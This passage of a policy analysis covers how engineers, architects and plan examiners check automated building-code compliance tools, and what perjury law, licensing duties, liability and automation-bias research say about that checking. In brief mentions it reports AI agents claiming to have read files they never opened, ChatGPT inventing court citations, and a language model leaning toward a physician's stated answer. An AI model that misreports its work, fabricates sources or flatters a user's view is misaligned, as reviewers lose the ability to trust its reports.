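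Under AB 253, the reviewer declares under penalty of perjury that the plans "do or do not comply" and that the reviewer performed the plan-checking function. The law has no "knowledge and belief" qualification and no provision on software. The city has ten business days to consider the report and either issue the permit or explain in writing why the plans do not comply. If it misses the deadline and the reviewer has found the plans compliant, the permit counts as approved. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, certifiers of some commercial refits must also attest to compliance under penalty of perjury.

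The City of San Diego's *AB 253 Private Plan Check Affidavit* (2025) is stricter than the Act. It requires the reviewer to certify having "personally performed" the review and having performed the plan check "in full". A reviewer who only ran a compliance tool and forwarded its results could not comfortably sign that. Checking the results against the drawings would probably be enough, though the form does not define how much of the checking has to be personal.

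A statement about a whole set of plans is also much easier to get wrong than one about a single item. CivCheck wrongly passed an average of 1.4 items per application in Seattle. If those errors had been spread randomly across applications, about three in four applications would have contained at least one. In that case, a private reviewer who corrected everything the tool flagged, checked nothing else and swore that the plans complied would usually have sworn to something false.

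Perjury requires more than a false statement. In Florida, a false statement in an affidavit of this kind is a misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in jail, only if the signer did not believe it. In California, the false statement must be wilful, and the maximum sentence is four years in prison. But California's Penal Code also treats an unqualified statement that the signer does not know to be true as equivalent to one that the signer knows to be false. That provision poses little risk to an honest professional who checked the plans and missed a window, but more to a reviewer who knew that they had read only the tool's summary.

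### England and New South Wales

English law puts more weight on the care taken. Since October 2023, amended Building Regulations have given named people duties that were unclear at Grenfell Tower. On a project with more than one contractor, the client must appoint a *principal designer*, a designer with control over the design work. The principal designer must plan, manage and monitor that work, and coordinate it so that the team takes all reasonable steps to ensure that a building built to the design would comply with the regulations. Every other designer has a similar duty for their own part. When the building is finished, the principal designer signs a statement that they fulfilled their duties.

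A local authority or a private firm called a registered building control approver then checks compliance, except on tall residential buildings, which go to the national Building Safety Regulator. Since 2024, these bodies have had to use *registered building inspectors* to assess plans and inspect work, and to take an inspector's advice before decisions such as whether to issue a final certificate. Inspectors must prove their competence for the type of building they work on and follow a code of conduct. The body, rather than the inspector, issues the certificate. A local authority does so when it has taken all reasonable steps and is satisfied that the work complies. The certificate is evidence of compliance, but not conclusive evidence.

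Breaching the Building Regulations is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Knowingly or recklessly giving a false certificate is also a crime. The Building Safety Regulator can also suspend or cancel an inspector's registration.

In New South Wales, a registered design practitioner who prepares a design for an important building element, such as the structure, the waterproofing or a fire safety system, must make a *design compliance declaration* stating whether the design complies with the Building Code of Australia. The requirement comes from the Design and Building Practitioners Act, which the state passed in 2020 after residents had to leave two cracked apartment towers in Sydney. The Act applied first to apartment buildings. It covers performance-based designs too, so the practitioner may have to declare outright that an argument about smoke and escape succeeds. A practitioner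 who knowingly makes a false or misleading declaration can be fined up to 220,000 Australian dollars, imprisoned for up to two years, or both.

| Signer | What the signer states | What the statement is mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| American engineer | The engineer prepared or supervised the work, and it meets the usual standards | Personal control and professional opinion |
| Florida private provider | The provider reviewed the plans, and they comply to the best of the provider's knowledge and belief | Personal review and a qualified result |
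| California private reviewer | The reviewer did the plan check, and the plans do or do not comply | Personal review and the result |
| English principal designer | The designer fulfilled duties that include taking reasonable steps | Care |
| New South Wales design practitioner | The design does or does not comply | The result |

It might seem that a certifier who promises a result has most reason to check a tool's output. The penalties complicate this. In New South Wales and Florida, the offence depends on what the signer knew or believed, so a certifier who honestly trusted a wrong report has made a false statement without committing it. In England, a designer who failed to take reasonable steps has breached the regulations whatever they believed. An American licensing board does not need to prove a lie either, because it can discipline an engineer for sealing work without responsible charge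 even if the design is sound. (The next section deals with negligence, which is a separate matter from these offences and professional penalties.)

Nobody who built the compliance tool signs any of these statements. The National Society of Professional Engineers has called for people who design or deploy AI that directly affects public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers.

### How professional bodies have applied these duties to AI

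The most detailed reasoning is in Case 24-2 of NSPE's ethics board, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, which the society later published for a wider readership as *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025). It concerns an experienced environmental engineer, "Engineer A". The mentor who had always reviewed Engineer A's reports had just retired. A client wanted a report on a groundwater contaminant, as well as plans and specifications for changes to the groundwater infrastructure at a site that Engineer A had observed for over a year.

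Engineer A used AI to prepare both a report and a set of plans. For the report, the engineer entered the client's information into a language tool, then checked the draft's main facts against journal articles and searched it for copied phrasing. The engineer made small changes and sealed the report. For the plans, the engineer used an AI drafting tool that was new to the market, gave the output a cursory review and adjusted some elements to suit the site. The client thought the report was satisfactory apart from some uneven writing, but found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

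The board decided that Engineer A had checked the report adequately. Engineer A knew the subject and had reviewed the draft much as one would review a junior engineer's work, so it remained under Engineer A's direction and control. But Engineer A was wrong to upload the client's confidential information without permission and to leave out technical citations. Using the drafting tool for the plans was acceptable, but Engineer A had failed to maintain responsible charge over its output before sealing them. The board wrote that AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work. An engineer should set the constraints beforehand, then question the result until they understand it.

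The board relied on its 1990 opinion about computer-aided drafting, in which it had named AI as the next development and warned that engineers might use such systems as a "crutch or substitute for judgement". That precedent supports the view that a new tool doesn't change who is responsible, but it is less helpful on how to check a compliance tool. A drafting program in 1990 drew the corridor that the engineer had specified, whereas a compliance tool reports whether the corridor is wide enough, which the engineer was supposed to judge.

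The opinion has two other weaknesses as a guide. The board inferred that the plans were inadequately reviewed partly from the errors the client found, but a careful reviewer can miss a misaligned dimension, and a lack of errors would not prove that a review was careful. The board is also inconsistent about disclosure. Its discussion says that AI shaped the documents so fundamentally that Engineer A should have disclosed its use, but its conclusion finds no professional or ethical duty to tell the client unless the contract requires it, and only recommends that engineers consider doing so.

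*Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), from the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, applies whether AI assists with the work or produces the final product. Licensees should give an AI system only data they have verified is accurate and complete. They must be able to understand the output and reproduce it without AI. They should also keep records of the inputs, the processing methods, their assessments of the tool and how they validated the results, to prove responsible charge later.

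Verifying the input catches faults that rerunning a program would not reveal. At Hartford, it would have meant checking whether the frame braced the top bars as the designers had assumed. Reproducing the output alone gives less protection. An engineer who copies 36 by 48 inches from the window schedule and multiplies by hand will get 12 square feet, as the tool did, and will miss that the window is too small.

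The guidelines are also unclear about how much checking a licensee must do. They require a licensee to be *capable* of reproducing an output, which may not mean actually reproducing it. If the ability alone is enough, an experienced engineer could meet this requirement without looking at a drawing, but an engineer who had to repeat every check by hand would save no time by using the tool. The instruction to review and validate outputs "regularly" does not resolve this.

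The state boards' national council, NCEES, adopted its own position in 2025. NCEES tells licensees to check AI outputs independently before using them, and recommends clearly documenting the methods, data sources and assumptions behind each result. Such documentation could be difficult with a commercial rule checker such as Solibri, whose users cannot fully see the logic behind a verdict. In January 2026, the Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent every licensee the position in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), warning that Idaho had not adopted it as law or as a rule. The board expected more guidance or regulation in the coming years.

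A Mississippi rule in force since 8 June 2026 forbids architects to delegate "critical decision-making responsibilities" to automated systems, technological tools or AI, according to the Mississippi State Board of Architecture's *New Architect Rules Effective June 8, 2026* (2026). The wording is broad enough to include a fixed-rule checker, so an architect could not avoid the rule by arguing that the software was not AI. The rule is hard to interpret from the board's summary, which does not define "critical". An architect who sizes an escape window and then runs a tool as a second check has made the decision herself, but if she is unsure whether the window complies and relies on the tool to decide, she has arguably delegated the decision.

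Architecture boards elsewhere have been slower to make rules. NCARB adopted a statement on AI after a workshop for 150 licensing board members in June 2024, according to Building Enclosure's *NCARB's Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture*. The California Architects Board (2026) included AI and the practice of architecture on its February 2026 agenda, as part of an update on NCARB's work.

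### How much checking responsible charge requires

Responsible charge mainly tests who controlled the preparation of a design. Suppose the architect of the six flats drew the plans herself, ran a compliance tool, read "67 checks, no problems found" and applied her seal. She had authority over every line and can explain the layout. On the usual definitions she was in responsible control, even though she accepted all 67 results without reading them. If the tool had drawn the plans and she had only looked them over, she would be in Engineer A's position. The doctrine therefore protects less well against software that checks designs than against software that produces them.

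A plan examiner is further outside responsible charge. Examiners review documents that other people have already prepared, which NSPE's definition excludes. Many are not licensed engineers or architects, so neither responsible charge nor North Carolina's guidelines would apply to them. How much an examiner checks depends on the department's own procedures.

Several of the standards mention checking, but none specifies how much is required. An architect could claim to have reviewed the report "in some detail" after opening the drawings for only the five riskiest of the 67 items, or for 40 of them. Utah's "thorough review" sounds stricter, and the NCEES position at least states that the check must be independent of the tool, but neither specifies which items to check or how closely.

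NSPE's comparison with human work is more useful because an engineer already has habits for reviewing a junior's drawings. But a tool may make mistakes in different places than a junior would, so an engineer relying on those habits could miss them. The habits may also be poor to begin with, as they were for the chief engineer in 1986 who sealed designs without reviewing them in detail.

The architects' definitions depend even more on habit, since they refer to the control that architects ordinarily exercise. If most architects came to accept a tool's corridor widths without measuring them, that could count as ordinary control. This may be reasonable if the tool has a good record on corridor widths, but the practice could spread to escape windows before anyone had measured how often the tool misses problems with them. The definitions also refer to the standard of care, which limits this risk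 because a common practice can still be careless.

It makes sense to leave the required amount of checking open. A fixed quota would be too much for a garden wall and too little for a hospital, and would soon be outdated as tools improved. NSPE's experience with Case 86-2 also suggests that engineers will not follow a standard they think impossible. The drawback is that a certifier learns what was enough only afterwards, from a board that already knows about the error. Writing as executive director of Florida's engineering board, Raybon (2025) asked in *Regulation in the AI Era* whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" an algorithm's work, and thought the state's current rules were not built for such technology.

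Boards are also unlikely to settle the matter quickly through discipline, because they depend largely on complaints. North Carolina's board had about 41,000 licensees, including firms, in December 2025 and 164 cases in its 2025 financial year. Evans reports that 47% of the engineering cases came from the public and only 5% from inspection departments. Nobody has a reason to complain about an engineer who barely looked at a tool's report if nothing has yet gone wrong with the building.

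## How reliance on a tool and liability affect each other

An owner who tries to recover the cost of repairs from a designer will ask how closely the designer checked the tool's report. Other designers may check their reports more closely because they could be asked the same question.

### Who pays for the window

Suppose a developer builds 40 townhouses to one design, each with the same undersized bedroom window. The architect's compliance tool passed the design, the architect sealed the drawings, and the city approved them. Three years later, a buyer's home inspector measures one of the windows and finds it too small. Fitting a compliant side-hinged window costs $2,500 per house, or $100,000 for all 40. The developer pays for the work and claims the money from the architect.

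A developer suing an architect for negligence must show that the architect owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused the loss. *Navigating the AI revolution* (2025), a briefing for the construction industry by the law firm Clark Hill, says the usual American standard is the reasonable care and competence that a designer's peers of good standing ordinarily exercise, unless a statute, code or contract demands more. The American Institute of Architects' standard owner-architect contract uses much the same measure.

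The undersized window may not prove negligence by itself, although American courts often treat a code violation as evidence of it. The two sides would mostly argue about what a competent architect does after reading "Escape window: pass". The developer's expert would probably say that anyone who designs bedrooms knows only half of such a window opens.

A developer suing a designer only has to persuade the court that its account is more likely than not to be true. Shields and Steffen, who work in risk management and claims for two insurance businesses in the Berkley group, call this the 51% threshold in *Managing Risk in a Dynamic Building Code Environment*. They warn that a designer can lose even with a sensible reading of an ambiguous rule. They say the designer remains responsible for interpreting the code even when an AI tool supplied the interpretation. If the tool was trained on an older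 edition of the code, the designer may not find out until permit review or inspection.

Designers are advised to record which edition they consulted and the basis for each decision. This record would help an architect who had checked the window, but it would help the developer if it showed that she had opened the tool's report for 40 seconds.

People who live in the houses have different claims. In many states, a later buyer who has no contract with the architect cannot sue in negligence for a purely financial loss, but a tenant who was injured because she could not climb out of the window can sue. Many states also bar claims after a fixed period from the end of construction, often about ten years, so if the problem with the window goes unnoticed for twenty years, the occupants may have no one left to sue.

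A public authority that approves defective building plans may not be liable for the resulting loss. In *Murphy v Brentwood District Council* (1990), an English council sent a builder's foundation calculations to consulting engineers, who missed errors in them. The council approved the plans on their advice. The house cracked, and its owner sold it for £35,000 less than its undamaged value. The House of Lords held that the council was not liable, because his loss was purely financial. New Zealand's courts took the opposite view. In *Invercargill City Council v Hamlin* (1996), their final court of appeal upheld an award against a council whose inspector had passed defective foundations.

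Many American authorities have statutory immunity. California's Government Code protects cities from claims over negligent inspections of other people's property. Florida's law on private plan review makes the city immune from claims over a private provider's mistakes, and requires the provider to carry at least $1 million of professional liability insurance per occurrence. A city with this protection can adopt a compliance tool without bearing much of the cost of the tool's errors.

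The architect might try to recover the loss from the tool's vendor, but software contracts usually make that difficult. One contractor tried after its bid for work at a Seattle hospital came out $1.95 million too low, blaming a fault in its bidding program that the maker, Timberline Software, had already corrected for some customers. In *M. A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corp.* (2000), the Washington Supreme Court still enforced a licence term that limited the contractor's remedy to the fee it had paid. The program did not use AI, but a vendor could put the same term in a contract for a compliance tool.

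An AI standard from RICS, the professional body for surveyors, took effect on 9 March 2026. According to *A new era for surveyors* (Cusack and Everett, 2025), it requires firms to consider a supplier's liability before adopting an AI system, and to document the risk if they cannot get the information. Firms must also tell clients in advance how they will use AI and what indemnity cover applies. The standard will be taken into account in disciplinary and legal proceedings. A small practice may meet these requirements, learn that the vendor accepts almost no liability, and still lack the bargaining power to change the terms.

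The injured tenant never agreed to those terms. In the European Union, a new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets people claim for injuries caused by defective products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive would not help the developer recover the cost of new windows.

Most of the $100,000 therefore falls on the architect's professional liability insurer, if the policy covers it. These policies cover negligence but commonly exclude guarantees that go beyond a professional's ordinary duty. If the architect certified without reservation that the townhouses complied, she might have given a guarantee that her policy excludes.

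Most architects' professional liability policies cover claims made during the policy year, regardless of when the architect did the work, so an exclusion added in 2029 could affect claims over drawings she sealed in 2026. In 2025, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including errors and omissions, that removes cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI. The draft does not show how many architects' policies contain such a clause, and a court might have to decide whether a fixed-rule checker counts as AI.

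Suppose the architect's policy has a $25,000 deductible and the vendor's contract caps its liability at the $3,000 annual fee. If the architect loses a $100,000 claim, she pays $25,000 and her insurer pays $75,000. Together they can recover at most $3,000 from the vendor. If her policy has an AI exclusion, she could pay at least $97,000 herself. If a faulty rule in the tool caused the mistake, other architects who used it could face similar claims, and their insurers would receive them around the same time.

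### Trusting the tool and refusing it

An architect who accepts a tool's result without checking it will struggle to defend that decision in court. Clark Hill's briefing equates responsible charge with judgement, oversight and the ability to explain, and contrasts these with "rubber-stamping machine-generated outputs".

American lawyers have faced penalties for a similar failure. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure that what they file is accurate. The lawyers made matters worse by standing by the citations after their opponents and the court questioned them. The case concerned court sanctions rather than negligence, and a lawyer can check whether a case exists much more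 easily than an architect can check a window's clear opening.

Clark Hill also argues the opposite in its briefing, that designers who refuse to use AI may one day face malpractice claims for it. It compares this to refusing to use computer-aided design today. The argument is based partly on product liability law, in which following industry custom is not always a defence. Clark Hill reports that in *Chown v. USM Corp.*, the Iowa Supreme Court held that an entire industry's inaction does not excuse failing to make feasible safety improvements.

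But that case concerned manufacturers. Clark Hill explains that courts compare architects and engineers with their peers and do not require them to adopt every feasible advance. A claim against a designer for refusing to use a compliance tool would therefore be weak until most competent designers used one, and the firm cites no decision against a designer for refusing AI. Its prediction may still prove right if adoption spreads, because courts would then compare designers who refuse the tools with peers who use them.

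The claimant would also have to prove that the tool would have prevented the loss. On Seattle's figures, a tool that missed 43% of violations would have caught 57%, just over the more-likely-than-not threshold, while one that missed 64% would have caught only 36%. But a court would want evidence about the particular violation, and the townhouse architect could show that this tool would have passed the window anyway. Few offices or vendors could supply such evidence for the claimant, because they do not know the miss rate for each rule.

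Using a tool creates an additional liability risk. If a report flags a 41-inch corridor and the architect dismisses the flag, the file will show that she was warned. If the tool wrongly passes the corridor, the file contains no such warning. Fear of litigation may therefore encourage designers to follow every flag, including unnecessary ones, without making them much more likely to question a pass.

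### Does the prospect of blame make people check?

Researchers have tested accountability, the expectation of having to explain one's actions, much more than legal liability. Skitka, who ran the flight-simulator experiments on automated aids, studied it with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in an experiment published in 2000. Students again flew simulated flights with an automated aid, but some had to justify their strategies and results. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) reports that greater accountability led to fewer omission and commission errors and better overall performance.

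In reviewing the experiment, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) note in *Check the box!* that the students who improved were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A building department examiner who has to explain why an approval was correct is in much the same position, but one whose manager asks only how many permits went out last week is accountable for output, which careful checking reduces.

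In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some professional pilots accountable while they flew scenarios in which the automation could mislead them. Unlike in the students' case, they found no significant effect on performance. Looking at the data afterwards, they found that pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes a similar pattern in parallel studies of students and pilots.

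Feeling accountable may have made those pilots check, or careful pilots may be more inclined to say they feel accountable. The researchers did not assign the feeling at random, so their comparison can't distinguish these explanations. Certifiers resemble the pilots more than the students, because they already work under a licence and sign their names. If an extra reminder of accountability has little effect on pilots, the same may be true of certifiers.

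A later experiment gave a more hopeful result. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 students identifying targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers had made accountable. So accountability may help most when a tool is often wrong. Even the 80% aid was wrong far more often than CivCheck's passes in Seattle, and a user who meets an error every few minutes needs less reminding to look for them.

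*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation. In both, a researcher was present as an authority figure, which may itself have made participants more careful. Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game alongside an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data.

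The groups differed significantly on three of 11 measures, namely how many resources the players shared, their own scores and their partner's scores. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The game measured cooperation rather than error detection, so its results are weak evidence of whether an examiner alone at a desk would check a window. Nobody knows how long the effect of accountability lasts either, as Wilkins points out, and a certifier would need it to last for a career.

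Telling people that they are responsible for a decision may not make them check an automated tool's output more. Kupfer and colleagues asked participants to choose job applicants with help from an AI dashboard. They told one group that the system could make errors, told another that they were responsible for the decision, and gave a third only general information. Only the group told about errors checked more. Participants who checked more tended to choose more suitable applicants. A notice above a compliance tool's approve button saying "You remain responsible for this decision" resembles the instruction that did not increase checking.

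The effort of checking a tool's results can also weaken the effect of accountability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. People with more favourable attitudes towards AI also corrected fewer mistakes. In plan review, a certifier who questions a pass must immediately do the extra work of opening more sheets and perhaps writing a correction.

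The cost of a missed violation arrives much later, if it arrives at all. Suppose it takes an architect ten minutes, worth $25, to check a window that the tool has passed. The chance that the pass is wrong is 7%, about the average in Seattle, and the chance that someone discovers the mistake and brings a successful claim is one in twenty. If the window is in a single townhouse and replacing it costs $2,500, her expected loss from not checking is

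0.07 × 0.05 × $2,500 = $8.75

which is less than the cost of checking. With 40 townhouses and a $25,000 deductible, the expected loss rises to $87.50, and checking pays. The one-in-twenty chance is a guess, and the sum leaves out her reputation, her licence and the possibility that someone dies. But if most violations never lead to a claim, the threat of paying for repairs gives a weak reason to check small items, and insurance weakens it further on large ones.

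Research on decisions about other people suggests that accountability works best when people know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves, and do not know the audience. This finding comes from a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which Wilkins summarises. A certifier knows beforehand that a court or licensing board could ask questions, but the more immediate audience is a supervisor or client whose views are usually well known. An examiner who knows that the department wants faster permits can satisfy it by approving.

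Tools may also make people feel less accountable. Cummings argues that a computer can become a "moral buffer" that lets users distance themselves from the consequences of their actions. Her main examples are weapons, so her argument applies only loosely to permits. But she also suggests that people may share responsibility with a computer as they do with colleagues, which fits the errors made by those of Skitka's students who thought the aid had taken over.

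### When blame falls on the person with least control

If accountability makes people check, it is because they can change the outcome. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes people who are blamed for outcomes they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation and the people who designed it and decided to use it.

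One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe that helped start the accident, but had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

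Newspapers mainly blamed human error. The presidential commission described problems throughout the system but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that people focused on their mistakes and paid less attention to the designers, managers and regulators who had made those mistakes likely.

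A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had already decided there was no basis for charging the company.

In plan review, the examiner whose name is on the approval is the person closest to an error, though other people may have chosen the tool, written its rules and determined the length of the review queue. Clariti's co-chief executive told Stateline that a planner has to vet the information if CivCheck makes a mistake. By his account, the examiner is responsible for the last check and could potentially be blamed for the error.

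One reply is that a certifier has more freedom than a control-room operator to check the computer's output. The drawings are available independently of the tool, and the certifier can refuse to sign. Cummings describes operators of the American Patriot missile system in Iraq who had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision. A plan examiner normally has days or weeks before a deadline, and can telephone the architect or measure a corridor without using the software.

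That reply works well for an architect who runs her own practice. She chose the tool, set the fee and controls the design. If she signs without checking the window, she still controls the decision. The reply works less well for an employee whose firm has budgeted one hour for a review that needs six. He can refuse to sign, but he may lose his job.

The law limits an examiner's power to refuse a permit. Under Florida's ten-day deadline for sealed affidavits, an examiner cannot withhold a permit because they have not had time to check the tool's work. The examiner may also be unable to see the tool's logic or find the clear opening in the drawings. The applicant could supply the manufacturer's data, but only if the examiner notices that it is missing.

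Another reply is that injured people need someone to hold to account. A tenant injured in a fire should not have to work out which of five companies trained a model before bringing a claim. Naming a certifier also makes it harder for a firm to assume, as one apparently did at Grenfell Tower, that others will handle fire safety.

Elish's argument is compatible with a legal system that holds the architect to account and lets her recover part of the loss from a vendor that wrote a faulty rule. But contracts and immunities often prevent the loss from being shared according to how much control each party had. In the townhouse example, the vendor made the original mistake but pays at most $3,000. Having a named signer also doesn't guarantee compensation, because a tenant who wins in court may receive little if the signer has few assets and no insurance for the claim.

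### Human oversight as a reason to adopt a weak tool

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requiring a person to supervise a tool can make things worse. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents on such supervision and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. The research mostly suggested that people could not reliably supervise algorithms as the policies expected. They often deferred to bad advice, and when they overrode an algorithm, they tended to do so in harmful ways.

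He also concludes from this that if supervision does not work but everyone believes it does, officials can approve a flawed tool they would otherwise have rejected. The agency and vendor can then praise the tool when it succeeds and blame its user when it fails. After Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man following a false facial-recognition match, the police chief, who had himself admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed a sloppy investigation.

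Green also sees a contradiction in the promise that a tool will only assist. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending when sentencing. It upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the estimate. Green argues that there is no reason to use a tool that must not change any decision.

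A building department can face the same contradiction. The tool saves no review time on a given set of drawings if examiners still check everything themselves, but if they check less, the department can no longer describe their review as a complete safeguard. Pre-screening partly avoids this problem because applicants can correct their drawings before an examiner sees them. The department could then save time through fewer review cycles without asking examiners to check less carefully.

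Part of Green's evidence transfers poorly to building rules. Many of the studies he cites concern predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which a judge can't verify when making the decision. Supervision should work better for prescriptive rules, because an examiner can check whether a corridor complies, provided that examiners have time. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that limited time and productivity targets lead reviewers to accept outputs routinely instead of scrutinizing them, and those pressures exist in permit offices too. Performance-based rules are closer to Green's cases because no single measurement can settle whether a design complies.

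Green proposes that an agency should first justify in writing why the tool suits the decision, with evidence that people using it make better decisions and that any planned supervision works. He thinks the public should then be able to review the justification, and that the agency should not use the tool without democratic approval. He does not want agencies to remove the human and leave the algorithm in charge.

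Seattle has partly met Green's standard by testing CivCheck and publishing its error rates. But the pilot did not measure how many of the tool's mistakes a reviewer would catch after seeing its result. The standard would require that figure before Seattle could offer its reviewers as the safeguard for automated compliance checks.

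## How a certifier can check a tool's output

A compliance report does not show which of its passes are wrong, but a certifier can decide when to open the report and which passes to check against the drawings. Both choices affect how many errors get through.

The review described here has seven steps. Nobody has tested the whole sequence on building certifiers. The experiments behind it mostly involved physicians, radiologists or people recruited online, and the findings are not all consistent.

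Suppose a plan examiner is reviewing the townhouse with the undersized bedroom window. A compliance tool has flagged four items and passed 56, including the window. The times below are rough estimates for one house.

| Step | What happens to the bedroom window | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List what the tool did not check | The tool has a rule for escape windows, so nothing looks wrong | 10 |
| 2. Confirm the code edition and the project's basic inputs | Both are right | 10 |
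| 3. Judge eight life-safety items from the drawings alone | The examiner finds that the clear opening is too small | 60 |
| 4. Open the tool's verdicts | The report lists the window as a pass | 5 |
| 5. Trace 12 other passed items to the drawing and the rule | A second chance to catch the error, if the examiner left the window out of step 3 | 60 |
| 6. Resolve disagreements and check the four flags | The examiner finds that the tool used the size of the whole window unit | 30 |
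| 7. Record the reasons | The examiner writes down both results and why they differ | 15 |

The total is a little over three hours, compared with more than five to check all 60 items by hand at the same pace. The examiner saves the difference by accepting 36 passes unchecked, so it matters which passes those are.

### Before opening the report

The examiner finds gaps in the tool's coverage by comparing the list of rules the tool tests with the department's own checklist. Any rule missing from the tool's list needs a manual check, which adds to the times above. The gaps can be large, as in Seattle's intake test. If the vendor supplies no list, the examiner has to treat every rule missing from the tool's report as unchecked. If the tool is an AI agent, the examiner should ask for a log of the files it opened, because agents have reported reading files they never opened.

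The examiner then confirms the settings that apply to the whole project, such as the code edition, local amendments, building type, number of storeys, units and the revision of the drawings. One wrong setting can invalidate dozens of verdicts. If the tool had treated the bedroom as a ground-floor room, for example, it would have applied a lower minimum area. The examiner should leave the tool's individual measurements until later, because reading "36 by 48 inches" at this stage could anchor the examiner's own judgement.

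Before looking at the tool's verdicts, the examiner judges the items whose failure could kill or trap someone. In a townhouse these might include the escape windows, the stairs, the smoke alarms and the fire-resisting wall between neighbours. For each one, the examiner finds the rule and the dimension, then writes down the result with its source. The elevation shows that only the lower half of the bedroom window slides open, and the manufacturer's data gives a clear opening that is too small in both area and height, so the examiner records a fail. This step catches the error and takes about ten minutes.

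A measurement protects an examiner from a tool's wrong output better than a hunch does. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told participants that an AI assistant had argued for a false position in four consecutive rounds. The assistant still persuaded participants 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own answer. In a separate experiment, participants who had the same warning but were very confident of their answer gave way 21% of the time. An examiner who has written only "looks small" is closer to the unsure participants.

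If the package doesn't give the clear opening, the examiner should write "cannot determine" and request the data. The examiner should write this entry before opening the verdicts too. Across five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, even though the advice was usually wrong. When participants weren't paid for accuracy, those with access to AI answered more questions but were correct about a third as often as those without it. Paying for accuracy reduced the effect but did not remove it.

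An architect checking her own design will find this step harder because she already believes the window complies. She can get closer to an independent view by measuring again from the finished drawings instead of trusting her memory of the design.

### Deciding first, seeing the answer first, or seeing only the evidence

A system uses *cognitive forcing* when it makes people think before they can accept its answer, for example by requiring them to commit to their own answer first. In an experiment with 199 people, *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that three forms of forcing reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

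Among specialists, committing to an answer before seeing the tool's output had a small effect. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked animal X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI system's results from the start, and eight recorded their own diagnoses first. On findings where the researchers expected experts to agree, the radiologists who committed first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, those who committed first did slightly worse (94% compared with 96%). With so few radiologists, these differences could be due to chance.

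The radiologists who committed first made little use of the AI. They changed their minds on only 70 of 10,560 findings, about 5% of those where they had disagreed with it. The AI was more accurate than they were overall, so they must have rejected a lot of correct advice. An examiner who has already decided that a staircase complies could dismiss a correct flag in the same way.

Physicians in the Everett trial were more willing to revise their answers. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 physicians work through diagnostic cases. Those who answered first scored 75% on average, and 82% after seeing a language model's analysis. Those who had the analysis from the start scored 85%, which was not significantly different from 82%. The model alone scored close to 90%, so the trial mostly measured how well physicians used good advice and gives little evidence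 on how well they resisted bad advice.

Everett and colleagues also noticed that the model seemed to lean towards the physician's answer when it was given one, despite instructions to analyse the case independently first. An examiner who wants a second opinion from a language-model assistant should therefore not enter their own conclusion beforehand.

Other results are mixed. In a kidney-disease trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians with AI suggestions listed the right diagnosis among their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% without them. Few clinicians abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Large Language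 Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a review of 52 healthcare studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one party handed its work to the other.

Committing to an answer first adds little time if the person has to examine the case anyway. The veterinary radiologists took about the same time in either order. The physicians who answered first took 57 seconds longer per case on average, a difference that chance could explain. The difference was 92 seconds after the researchers excluded people who had not followed the instructions. But an examiner who would otherwise have accepted the pass without looking has to spend the whole ten minutes.

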